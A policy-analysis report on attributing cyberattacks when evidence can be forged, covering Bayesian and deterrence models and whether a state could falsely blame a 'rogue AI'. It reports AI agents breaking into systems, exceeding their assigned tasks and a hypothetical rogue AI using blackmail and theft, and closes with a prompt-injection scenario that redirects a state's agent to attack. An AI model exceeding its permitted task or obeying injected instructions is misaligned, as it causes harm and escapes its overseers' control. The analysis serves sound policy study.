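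Investigators may have much more evidence than a malware classifier, as the SolarWinds case shows. In 2020, hackers hid malware in updates to a program made by SolarWinds, an American company, and used it to spy on US government agencies and large firms. Rani and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence that led security companies to the hacking group APT29. A malware classifier would have had only the first, which was that the code resembled the group's earlier malware. The hackers had also disguised their command-and-control servers with methods the group had used before, stayed quietly in the networks for months using legitimate logins, and chosen targets that matched the group's usual interests.

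A forger who is observed for months also has many more chances to make mistakes, as the GRU and Lazarus both did. An experiment that examines one file at a time cannot measure how often such mistakes happen.

The DEF CON contest also lacked political motives. Every team had a reason to attack every other, so the choice of victim gave no clue to the attacker's identity.

US officials relied on secret intelligence when they blamed the GRU for the Olympic attack, and no public experiment includes such evidence. A classifier's failure on altered files therefore doesn't mean that an intelligence agency would be as easy to deceive. On the other hand, the forgers in these experiments could change only code or text. They could not leave entirely real traces by taking over a rival's servers, as Turla did.

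The labels in all these datasets identify only the programmer, team, hacking group or language model. They do not record whether anyone gave an order, or who did, so researchers cannot use them to test how well anyone can tell a directed operation from the actions of a rogue AI.

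## Formal models of blame when evidence can be faked

An investigator who knows that evidence can be forged still has to decide how much to believe it, a decision covered by Bayes' rule from probability theory. A government then has to decide whether to respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, covers this decision because attackers try to predict how their victim will read the evidence.

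### A fingerprint that might be forged

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Evidence that is equally probable under both has a ratio of 1 and does not change their relative odds.

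The following example uses invented numbers. Malware has wiped a company's computers. Analysts judging only by the target and the political situation see a 30 per cent chance that North Korea did it, 60 per cent that Russia did, and 10 per cent that somebody else did. They then find a build fingerprint (a pattern left by a particular set of programming tools) that they recognise from earlier North Korean malware. The fingerprint appears in half of all North Korean attacks.

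Suppose any other attacker would forge this fingerprint only once in 1,000 attacks. The fingerprint is then 500 times as probable if North Korea is guilty as it is if another attacker is (a likelihood ratio of 0.5 divided by 0.001). The odds of North Korean guilt rise from 3:7 to about 214:1, a probability of about 99.5 per cent. If others would instead forge it in one attack out of five, the likelihood ratio is only 2.5, and the odds rise to 15:14, a probability of about 52 per cent.

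| What the analysts know | North Korea | Russia | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target and the politics | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Fingerprint present; others forge it in 1 attack in 1,000 | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Fingerprint present; others forge it in 1 attack in 5 | 52% | 41% | 7% |
| Fingerprint present and proven to be a forgery | 2% | 84% | 14% |

The malware is the same in the second and third rows, and the fingerprint may be genuine in both. Only the analysts' estimate of how often others forge it has changed. Known forgeries therefore weaken genuine evidence too. A real example of such a fingerprint is the Rich header that the GRU copied into Olympic Destroyer to frame North Korea. North Korea gained some benefit once Kaspersky exposed the copy, because analysts then had reason to trust matching headers less in later cases, including attacks that Lazarus really carried out.

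The last row assumes that North Korea would forge its own fingerprint as a double bluff in one attack out of 100, while others would still forge it in one out of five. Proof of forgery almost clears North Korea. But Russia remains six times as likely as the others, because the proof does not distinguish one possible forger from another.

Analysts can't tell from the exposed cases how often attackers forge such clues, but they can calculate how rare forgery must be to support a given level of confidence. To be 90 per cent sure of North Korea's guilt in this example, they would have to believe that others forge the fingerprint in fewer than about one attack in 42. For 75 per cent confidence, the limit is one in 14.

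A second clue with the same likelihood ratio of 2.5 raises the probability from 52 to 73 per cent if it is independent of the first, but adds nothing if the two clues always appear together in both real and forged malware.

AI may make such forgeries more common by making imitation easier, but according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), it could also help investigators by processing large amounts of complex information.

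### Deterrence with imperfect attribution

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), attackers adjust their behavior to what the defender will believe, whereas Bayes' rule takes that behavior as given. The model has one defender and any number of possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender can't see who acted, but it receives a signal that represents all its evidence, such as the choice of target, server locations and coding style. It then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

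The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can miss an attack, as Iran did for over a year while the Stuxnet worm damaged its uranium centrifuges and engineers blamed faulty parts. It can blame the wrong attacker. Or it can see an attack where there was none. In 2018, the US Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database that was actually a test by hackers working for the party in Michigan.

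An attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender suffers a large loss from any attack. It recovers *y* by punishing the guilty party, but punishing an innocent one yields *y* − 1, which is a loss because *y* is always below 1. Only the attacker knows its *x*, and only the defender knows *y*.

Given these payoffs, the defender retaliates against a suspect when *y* is greater than 1 − *b*, where *b* is its belief, from Bayes' rule, that the suspect is guilty. A defender with a *y* of 0.25 needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. An attacker attacks when *x* is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its own risk of retaliation.

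The main result follows from combining the two rules. Suppose North Korea starts attacking more often. Whenever the defender detects an attack, it suspects North Korea more and everybody else less. The others face less risk of retaliation for their own attacks, so they attack more too. Deterring one country therefore depends on how all the others behave, even if they never communicate. Baliga and colleagues use this to criticise the 2018 US cyber strategy for concentrating on Russia and China. If other countries felt safe and attacked more, Russia and China would look less suspicious and could also attack more.

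Such a spiral doesn't have to end with everyone attacking all the time, because suspicion depends on how often the attackers attack relative to each other. If they all double their attacks, none of them looks any less guilty. The model has only one equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing their own.

### Why better detection can weaken deterrence

Baliga and colleagues illustrate their most surprising result with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the possible attackers. Each possible attacker has a one-in-three chance of being able to attack, and Iran needs to be 75 per cent sure before it retaliates. Iran then improves its detection so that it notices every Israeli attack.

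| Attack by | Iran notices nothing | It looks Israeli | It looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | never |
| Israel, after the improvement | never | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. An attack that looks Israeli is 76 per cent likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases. The threat of retaliation deters each country from attacking when it has little to gain.

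Afterwards, Iran detects the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. At the old attack rates, an attack that looks Saudi is only 38 per cent likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for those. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. The extra Saudi attacks mean that an attack that looks Israeli is only 62 per cent likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating for those too. Both countries then attack whenever they can, and the chance of an attack in each round rises from 43 to 67 per cent.

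More certainty can also weaken deterrence. In a second example, the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only a quarter of North Korea's attacks. When an apparent attack comes from North Korean servers without the snippet, American officials are more likely to suspect a false alarm. They therefore retaliate less often, and the probability that North Korea attacks rises from 25 to 33 per cent. The invented fingerprint above has the same drawback. If others almost never forge it, its absence lowers the probability of North Korean guilt from 30 to about 18 per cent.

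Reducing false alarms, by contrast, always strengthens deterrence in this model. So does detecting more attacks, if the defender correctly identifies the culprits of the newly detected ones. If the defender would not have punished the real culprit anyway, it is better off missing an attack than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party. These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's detection is. An improvement they didn't know about could only help the defender.

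In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate the others. This attacker does best to imitate a group that attacks often, uses methods the attacker can copy, and is easy to detect and recognise. The real attacks of an easily recognised group nearly always point to that group, so evidence against it makes everyone else look innocent. But the more often the imitator copies one group, the more the defender suspects the imitator when that group's traces appear.

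The defender in this model knows exactly how often the imitator copies each group. A false flag therefore makes evidence less informative but never surprises the defender the way the CyberCaliphate surprised the French government in 2015. This makes the model more useful for studying how the possibility of false flags affects deterrence in the long run than for predicting whether a particular one will work.

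Baliga and colleagues also consider a defender who can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation. Commitment reduces attacks by everyone, but the best policy can mean retaliating less after some signals. In one example, the defender retaliates after strong evidence in 75 per cent of cases, up from 50, and stops retaliating after middling evidence. With fewer real attacks, a larger share of the middling signals are false alarms. Their *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) advises Washington to retaliate strongly when an attack's origin is clear and to hold back when it isn't.

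Threats alone may be less useful than a real commitment. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, study a defender that can announce, but not prove, how strongly it could retaliate. If attackers believed every announcement, a weak defender would always claim to be strong, so full honesty cannot last. Partly informative announcements can still deter attacks. In some cases, the defender gains by using them to invite more attacks, partly because its retaliation then hits an innocent party less often.

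### When a victim does best to say nothing

In 2007 Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria had little doubt about who had done it, but did not immediately accuse Israel. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) presents a model called the blame game to explain such silence.

The game has an attacker and a victim. The attacker may be vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it through a counterattack or political damage. The victim may be knowledgeable, meaning that it can tell whether the attacker is vulnerable. Each player knows its own type but has to estimate the other's. The attacker moves first, and if it attacks, the victim chooses between blaming it and staying silent.

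| The victim's response | Attacker's payoff | Payoff of a knowledgeable victim | Payoff of another victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames a vulnerable attacker | *G* − *l* | *g* − *L* | *g* − *L* |
| Blames an attacker it can't hurt | *G* | −*L* − *c* | −*L* − *C* |
| Stays silent | *G* | −*L* − *N* | −*L* − *n* |

The attacker gains *G* by attacking, and the victim suffers damage *L*. If the victim successfully blames the attacker, the attacker loses *l* and the victim gains *g*. Blaming an attacker that doesn't care makes the victim look weak or invites reprisals. The victim's loss is then *c* with good evidence and *C* without it, where *C* is at least as large as *c*. Staying silent also hurts the victim, mainly through public anger. That loss is *N* if the victim clearly knows who attacked and *n* otherwise, where *N* is at least as large as *n*.

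A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. If the attacker isn't vulnerable, the victim should tolerate the attack whenever it loses less by staying silent than by assigning blame (*N* < *c*). Edwards and colleagues place Syria in this second case, along with Japan, which did not directly accuse China of cutting off rare earth exports to force the release of a fishing captain.

A victim that isn't knowledgeable should blame the attacker if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*). If, to use invented numbers again, *g* is 2, *C* is 4 and *n* is 1, the victim needs a probability above 50 per cent. If public anger raises *n* to 3, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent, so an accusation can become rational without any new evidence.

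An attacker that isn't vulnerable always attacks, however good the victim's evidence. If *l* is greater than *G*, a vulnerable attacker doesn't attack when it expects the victim to blame it. If the victim seems too unsure to blame anyone, a vulnerable attacker holds back only when the chance that the victim is secretly knowledgeable exceeds *G*/*l*.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution. This seems too strong even by their own results, because a vulnerable attacker with more to lose than to gain may attack a victim that is guessing, but not one that knows. They also find that a large gap in attribution skills between two rivals is dangerous, because the less skilled one expects to be attacked and may attack first.

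In this model, a third party or an accident can start a conflict. If the victim thinks its rival is responsible and the conditions for blame hold, it will blame the rival, which may then strike back as a victim itself. But the third party is not a player and doesn't choose whom to frame. The only false flag Edwards and colleagues discuss is a victim knowingly blaming an innocent party, and they exclude it. The model also doesn't distinguish doubt about who attacked from doubt about whether blame would hurt, though different evidence would settle each.

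Neither model accounts for doubt about whether an attack was ordered, which is the doubt a rogue-AI claim raises. Edwards and colleagues note that tracing an attack to a military base can leave open whether anyone authorized it. A state can avoid this problem by assigning blame regardless of intent. In 2008, after a smaller group had fired rockets from Gaza, Israel announced that it would hold Hamas accountable for every attack from the territory. The model predicts that Hamas would restrain the group if the harm from being blamed would outweigh the gain from the attacks, and according to the paper, Hamas usually did.

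### Planted clues as competing arguments

Shakarian, Simari and colleagues (2014) tried to formalise the investigator's reasoning in *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare*. Their framework assigns probabilities to what analysts observe, such as a hint in the malware about its author. It draws conclusions, such as "this country carried out the attack", separately, using rules that can contradict each other. The system builds every argument that the rules allow and checks which arguments defeat which, generally preferring one that uses more specific information. It then calculates a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each conclusion.

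In the paper's example, a fictional country's strength in science suggests that it could have carried out an attack, but its lack of experience suggests that it couldn't. The system estimates a probability of between 50 and 100 per cent that the country was capable of the attack. An analyst can trace which observations and rules produced this wide range.

An analyst represents planted clues by adding rules that create counter-arguments. One such rule might be that a hint in the code doesn't count against a country if outsiders have had copies of its malware. But the analyst has to think of the deception before writing the rule, and the framework can't supply how often clues are forged. A later version, *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016), includes an explicit statement that a team was deceptive during a given period.

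Game theorists often model deception as a false message that the receiver cannot check. *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (2017) instead models deception that the receiver can sometimes detect. That model is closer to the case of Olympic Destroyer, where the copied header contradicted the rest of the file.

### Do governments behave this way?

Both main models can explain why governments so often fail to retaliate, which makes it hard to test one against the other. In the early 2000s, hackers took helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from US military networks in a campaign known as Titan Rain. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes the lack of retaliation to uncertainty about who was responsible. Investigators had traced the attacks to China, but Baliga and colleagues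 argue that China's reputation makes it an obvious country for other attackers to impersonate. Chinese hackers can then deny their own attacks by pointing to that possibility, just as North Korea benefits from the forged fingerprint.

Another explanation, based on the blame game, is that Washington had no response that would have hurt China enough. This fits some later cases better. Edwards and colleagues note that the United States also showed restraint after Chinese hackers stole the personal data of 21.5 million people from government databases, although sources close to the government rated its ability to trace attacks as excellent. Baliga and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a defender who knows the culprit always gains from punishing it. The Stimson Center (2025), an American think tank, likewise sees cyber deterrence as mainly a matter of political resolve.

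Russia's behaviour before the 2016 US election also fits the blame game. Washington publicly blamed Moscow for the theft of Democratic Party emails as pressure to respond grew, even though President Obama doubted that shaming Russia publicly would have much effect. A model based only on the strength of the evidence would not predict this.

There is little evidence that attackers pose as the most suspect country. Baliga and colleagues cite the Olympic attack and Turla's use of Iranian tools. Turla was probably using Iranian access mainly to spy, so its choice may have had little to do with Iran's reputation. The Olympic attackers' choice of North Korea fits the prediction better because of that country's record of destructive attacks, although it was a less plausible suspect that evening because its leader's sister was at the ceremony.

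Both models also assume that the victim knows every possible attacker. American officials wrongly suspected Iraq of the 1998 Pentagon intrusions. According to Baliga and colleagues, they sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic appeared to come from. The intruders were teenagers, who would not have been on any list of hostile states. In Bayesian terms, the officials had given too little probability to "others".

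Unknown parties can also affect what happens after a victim strikes. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) notes that attribution games fix the list of players, and asks when striking a known enemy is still the best choice if unseen parties might react. In one example, an agent knows that its neighbour will attack. If nobody else acts, striking first gains the agent 0.722 periods of expected survival. But an unseen party could punish the strike or reward restraint, which could leave the striker up to 0.9 periods worse off than if it had held back. Striking is therefore sure to be the better bet only if the chance that an unseen party acts is at most 0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9), or 44.5 per cent. This is a worst-case limit for an agent that knows nothing about the unseen parties, and a government with good intelligence could accept a higher chance.

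In a crisis, the most important assumption in both models is that the victim has all the evidence it will ever get when it decides. In practice, evidence arrives over weeks or years. A government that found the invented fingerprint on the first day and thought forgery very rare would be 99.5 per cent sure of North Korea's guilt. A month later, proof of forgery could bring that down to 2 per cent. Kaspersky took 27 days to publish its proof in the Olympic case.

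A government that must act before such tests are finished has to rely on its prior beliefs and on the clues that are easiest to find, which are often the easiest to plant. Public anger may also be strongest in those first days, and in the blame game, anger lowers how certain a victim needs to be before accusing someone. Baliga and colleagues recommend announcing in advance a policy of holding back when evidence is ambiguous, which would give leaders a reason to wait. The policy would not help if waiting were dangerous, for example because the attack was still going on.

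## The argument that a "rogue AI" claim could hide a state operation

When an accused state says that its AI acted alone, a sceptic would give the claim little weight, reasoning as follows:

1. States disguise their cyberattacks.
2. A state that ordered an attack would gain by saying that its AI acted alone.
3. The proof, such as the AI's instructions and logs, is in the claimant's hands.
4. Innocent and guilty states would therefore say the same thing.
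5. A rival should therefore give the claim little weight.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Writers have defended the first three steps separately, mostly when discussing companies. The last two steps and the application to governments are a reconstruction.

### Who has argued for the premises

The GRU and Lazarus have both planted evidence, so there is little doubt that states disguise attacks. Some writers expect AI to make this easier. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Dubber and Lazar expect governments to build fully autonomous cyberweapons. They note that offensive cyber tools are cheap, easy to deny and especially useful to small powers, and they warn governments not to give autonomous cyberweapons to proxy groups to gain plausible deniability. They treat loss of control as a real danger but do not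 discuss whether a state might fake it.

The idea that blaming the AI is convenient comes mainly from critics of AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and many news reports called the models rogue. Hannes Cools, a social scientist quoted in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, objected that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the framing drew some of the criticism away from the company. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel paraphrased OpenAI's message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour may end up making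 the company's defence for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* similarly warns about people who blame weapons for malfunctioning instead of taking responsibility for their own decisions.

These critics accuse companies of hiding carelessness, and none of them suggests that OpenAI ordered the attack. The sceptic's argument requires a larger deception, in which a government hides that it ordered an attack. The government's likely motive would be to avoid retaliation, since a rival will probably respond less harshly to an accident than to an attack.

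There is better evidence that whoever makes a "rogue AI" claim also holds the proof. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that detecting a loss of control depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. After the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face learned whose models were responsible only when OpenAI told it. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for disclosure. Five days later, according to the title of Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Hugging Face had published a detailed account and OpenAI had published seven bullet points.

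An order to an AI agent may also leave less evidence than an order to a team of hackers. The GRU officers charged over the Olympic attack left a trail of messages, searches and logins. In Dubber and Lazar's model of an autonomous attack, a state sponsor types an instruction such as "disrupt elections in country X" and the software plans and carries out the attack. A single officer could give that instruction without telling anyone, so spy agencies might have no conversations about it to intercept.

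### How far the claim should change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule can show how much the argument depends on guilty states making the claim as often as innocent ones. Suppose Belland has traced the wiper in its port to Ardia's defence ministry. Before Ardia responds, Belland's analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that the attack was unintended. They also expect a state whose AI really went rogue to say so 90 per cent of the time. Both figures are invented.

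In 1,000 such cases, 100 attacks would be unintended and 900 ordered. The innocent states would make the claim 90 times. If guilty states made it 60 per cent of the time, they would add 540 false claims, so 90 of the 630 claims, or about 14 per cent, would be true. If guilty states made it 5 per cent of the time, they would add 45 false claims, and 90 of the 135, or about 67 per cent, would be true.

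| Chance of an accident before the claim | After it, if guilty states make it 60% of the time | After it, if guilty states make it 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 15% |
| 10% | 14% | 67% |
| 30% | 39% | 89% |

The claim is uninformative only if guilty states make it exactly as often as innocent ones. With a starting estimate of 10 per cent that the incident was an accident, Belland should think an accident more likely than not if guilty states make the claim less than 10 per cent of the time.

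The claim could even count against Ardia, if guilty governments make it more often than innocent ones. An innocent government may not know what its agent has done, or may not want to reveal a secret programme. If innocent governments made the claim 30 per cent of the time and guilty ones 60 per cent, hearing it would lower the chance of an accident from 10 to about 5 per cent.

A state's failure to make the "rogue AI" claim is also evidence. If innocent states make the claim 90 per cent of the time and guilty ones 60 per cent, a state that doesn't make it has only about a 3 per cent chance of being innocent. An innocent government therefore has a reason to make the claim even if it expects few people to believe it.

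The starting estimate is as uncertain as the rates. *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that similar reports about Anthropic and Meta models followed the OpenAI news. These accidents make a rogue-AI claim more plausible than before 2026. But they happened while companies were testing their models, and attackers also use AI agents deliberately. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* contrasts the accidents with a Chinese-linked group's use of Anthropic's Claude for espionage and an attack on Taiwan in the summer of 2026. Counting the public cases would not show how common accidents are, because these companies announced theirs and governments usually keep their operations secret.

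Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push states into using autonomous cyberweapons before fully testing them, which would make real accidents more common. The chance that an incident was an accident also depends on the target. An estimate of 10 per cent would be too low for an agent that broke into a company to steal the answers to its own test, and probably too high for one that wiped the computers at a rival state's port during a dispute.

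### The cost of admitting an attack

A successful false flag lets the attacker escape blame altogether. By contrast, a state that says its AI went rogue admits that its own systems did the damage and that it failed to control them, so guilty states might seldom choose this excuse. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the OpenAI incident by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. A government that blamed a rogue AI could face demands for compensation or for limits on its AI programme.

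The admission does much less harm once the victim knows where the attack came from. In May 1960, after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, NASA announced that a weather research aircraft might have strayed off course when its pilot had trouble with his oxygen supply. The United States could not plausibly deny that the plane was American, so it denied only that the intrusion was intentional. The story collapsed within days, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revealed that the pilot was alive and in custody.

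The timing of a rogue-AI claim therefore affects how believable it is. A guilty state that nobody suspects does best to say nothing, so the 5 per cent rate is more realistic for an early confession. Once a rival has published proof of the attack's origin, a guilty state has fewer options, and 60 per cent is more realistic. OpenAI came forward while Hugging Face still didn't know who had attacked it. A company hiding an ordered attack would have had little reason to come forward then unless it expected to be found out.

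### Legal responsibility for an uncontrolled system

Under current law, a guilty state probably could not escape legal responsibility by blaming its AI, which gives it less reason to do so. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Article 4 treats the conduct of a state organ, such as an army or intelligence service, as the conduct of the state. Under Article 7, this holds even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions.

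Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, argue that autonomy makes no legal difference because the same rules apply whether a human or a machine performed the act. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, also considers autonomy a weak basis for a state to deny responsibility, since the laws of war make it answerable for its own weapons' malfunctions. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* bases the state's responsibility on the commander who authorises a weapon's use, but treats weapons that can change their own operating rules as a separate problem.

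Albader considers whether a state could plead force majeure instead. This defence applies when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond a state's control makes it impossible for the state to meet its obligations. Under Article 23, a state can't use the defence if it helped cause the situation or accepted the risk. A state that built an agent to break into networks and then connected it to the internet would probably be barred on both grounds.

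The law is more lenient when the agent belongs to a company or a private group of hackers. Article 8 then makes the state responsible only if it directed or controlled the conduct. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). Even financing and equipping a group, choosing its targets and planning its operation were not enough under that test, as Nayak and colleagues explain. A state seeking legal cover would therefore do better to have a company run the agent and blame it afterwards. Whether the company would be liable is unsettled, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

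Companies are also becoming harder to separate from governments. Just Security describes a US presidential memorandum from the summer of 2026 that creates a programme for private companies to carry out cyber operations, under government control, against foreign criminal groups. Just Security also cites reports that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use an AI model for offensive operations. A foreign government that hears an American company blame a rogue model now has more reason to ask whether the company was working for the US government.

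A future treaty could make the excuse more useful. Nayak and colleagues propose a text that would make a state responsible for its autonomous cyberweapons unless it could prove that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits and that humans had enough control over the system when the state deployed it. They measure control on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how well the state understands the system, how well it can predict, override and audit the system's actions, and how much time it has to intervene.

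The pass mark rises with the likelihood that the target is civilian. It is 0.875 when that likelihood is 85 per cent, and 0.98 for a purely civilian target such as a hospital. Nayak and colleagues imagine a well-governed system that scores 0.91, so its owner could use the "rogue AI" excuse in the first case but not the second. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative. A state whose agent kept no logs would score lower, which gives honest governments a reason to keep them.

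A government that falsely blamed a rogue AI would probably care more about avoiding retaliation than avoiding legal responsibility. Nayak and colleagues reviewed 11 operations attributed to states and found that the technical attribution was fairly strong but that legal consequences and compensation were almost entirely absent. The government might even accept liability, because offering to pay for the damage would make its claim of an accident more believable. The officers who gave the order could also benefit, since autonomy does make it harder to hold individuals responsible.

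### The precedent of "patriotic hackers"

The known false flags only indirectly support the sceptic's argument, because the attackers framed someone else. These cases show that some states will deceive investigators, but not that they would falsely blame a rogue AI.

A closer precedent is the claim that patriotic hackers acted on their own. In April and May 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial in its capital, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. Estonian ministers blamed the Russian government, which denied involvement. Estonia asked Russia to help with its investigation under a legal assistance treaty, but Russia refused. In 2009, an activist from Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth movement, said he and others had carried out the attacks. It is still unclear whether Russian officials encouraged them.

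Vladimir Putin used the same explanation in June 2017, when journalists asked about Russian interference in foreign elections. He compared hackers to artists who act on their mood, and said patriotic ones might go after people who speak ill of Russia. He denied that the Russian state did such things. In July 2018, the US Department of Justice charged 12 GRU officers over the theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016. If those charges are correct, Putin's explanation was a cover for a directed operation.

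Guilty governments have been willing to concede that an attack may have come from their country while denying that they ordered it. It is therefore hard to argue that a guilty government would almost never blame a rogue AI. But patriotic hackers are a believable excuse partly because some of them are real, and rogue AIs are now believable for the same reason.

Unlike volunteers, an AI agent on a defence ministry's computers is inside the government, which is one disadvantage for a state that wants to blame it. The advantage is that the agent can't be arrested abroad or boast to a journalist. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* envisages states placing independent AI attackers around the world, with few features that link them to their makers, as an alternative to human proxies. A state could then combine the two excuses by denying any connection with both the agent and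 whoever launched it.

### Asking the claimant for access

Belland could test Ardia's claim by asking for the agent's instructions, its logs and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Belland's engineers could then give the same model the same instructions in a replica of the port's network and see whether it attacks.

Ardia's response would itself be evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that innocent states would grant access half the time and guilty ones 10 per cent of the time. If Belland initially put the chance of an accident at 14 per cent, Ardia's agreement would raise it to about 45 per cent. A refusal would lower it only to about 8 per cent, because innocent states often refuse too.

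Innocent states have good reasons to refuse. Dubber and Lazar point out that cyberweapons are hard to verify because revealing the flaws they exploit destroys their value. Handing over the weights would also give Belland a working copy of the agent.

India faced a similar request in March 2022, after one of its missiles landed in Pakistan. India said a technical malfunction during maintenance had caused an accidental launch. Pakistan called for a joint investigation, but India conducted its own, and in August it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. Pakistan did not retaliate, even though it never got the access it wanted. The missile was reportedly unarmed and killed nobody, which made India's explanation easier to accept.

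Even full access might not settle the matter, because Ardia would choose which files to hand over and could have written harmless-looking instructions after the attack. Genuine instructions can also be misleading. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025, the hackers told the AI agent that it was carrying out defensive security tests. Anyone who read those instructions without knowing who wrote them might have mistaken a directed operation for an authorised test.

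Ardia might also tell only part of the truth. Just Security warns that operators could lose control of agents sent against real targets and cause more damage than they expected. If Ardia had ordered the agent to spy on the port and the agent then wiped the port's systems, Ardia could truthfully say that nobody had ordered the destruction. Belland would need to ask what task the agent had, as well as whether anyone had ordered the wiper.

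Records made before an attack are more useful because they are harder to fake. Just Security recommends tamper-proof logs for any AI used in the new American programme. Ardia could, for example, give a neutral country a digital fingerprint of each day's logs. If Ardia later changed the logs, they would no longer match the fingerprint, but it could still run a second agent without logs.

Existing plans for dealing with a rogue AI offer little help. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls verification crucial and very challenging but does not cover it or the geopolitical implications.

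### A real rogue AI that looks like a state

A government that worries about false rogue-AI claims could make the opposite mistake and blame a state for what a rogue AI did. Investigators have often taken skill as a sign of state involvement. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggested that perhaps only nation-states could carry out a cyberattack that physically damaged critical infrastructure. It also warned that difficulty attributing AI-driven attacks could raise the risk of war.

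A skilled attack is now weaker evidence that a state was behind it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test by British and American government institutes on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. The strongest AI models completed it in six or seven out of ten attempts. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that traditional defence planning concentrates on human adversaries. Governments may therefore be slow to adjust.

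A rogue AI could leave traces that nobody planted but that still point to a particular country. It might run on computers it had broken into there, or copy a routine from a published analysis of that country's malware because the routine worked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an AI outside human control could adopt the methods of rogue states, including blackmail and diverting money to fund its activities. North Korea already steals money through hacking, so investigators could easily mistake an AI that robbed banks to pay for computing power for a North Korean operation.

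If investigators blamed the wrong state, that state would be in a worse position than Ardia. Its denial would be true, but it would have no logs to show because the agent was never its own. The Al Habtoor Research Centre describes a scenario in which an attack made with widely available AI tools could be the work of a state, a proxy or a criminal group. The accused state denies everything, and each side interprets the attack according to its own assumptions. A rogue AI would be another suspect, and a rival could easily mistake the lack of logs for a cover-up.

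### A state that frames a rival's AI

Suppose Cormark attacks the port and wants Belland to blame Ardia's AI. Cormark might hope to start a conflict between Belland and Ardia, or bring international pressure on Ardia's AI programme.

The easiest way would be to use the same AI model as Ardia, if anyone can download it. The security company Conscia expects that two unrelated attackers using the same agent on similar networks could leave very similar traces. Belland might recognise the agent's behaviour and wrongly conclude that it had identified the operator.

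Alternatively, Cormark could take control of an agent that Ardia is really running. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* warns that attackers may be able to do this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, Cormark could put text on a web page telling Ardia's agent that the port's network is part of its test. If the agent obeyed, it would attack from Ardia's computers with Ardia's tools. Ardia would find that none of its officers had given an order and might sincerely announce that its AI had gone rogue, even though Cormark had directed the attack.

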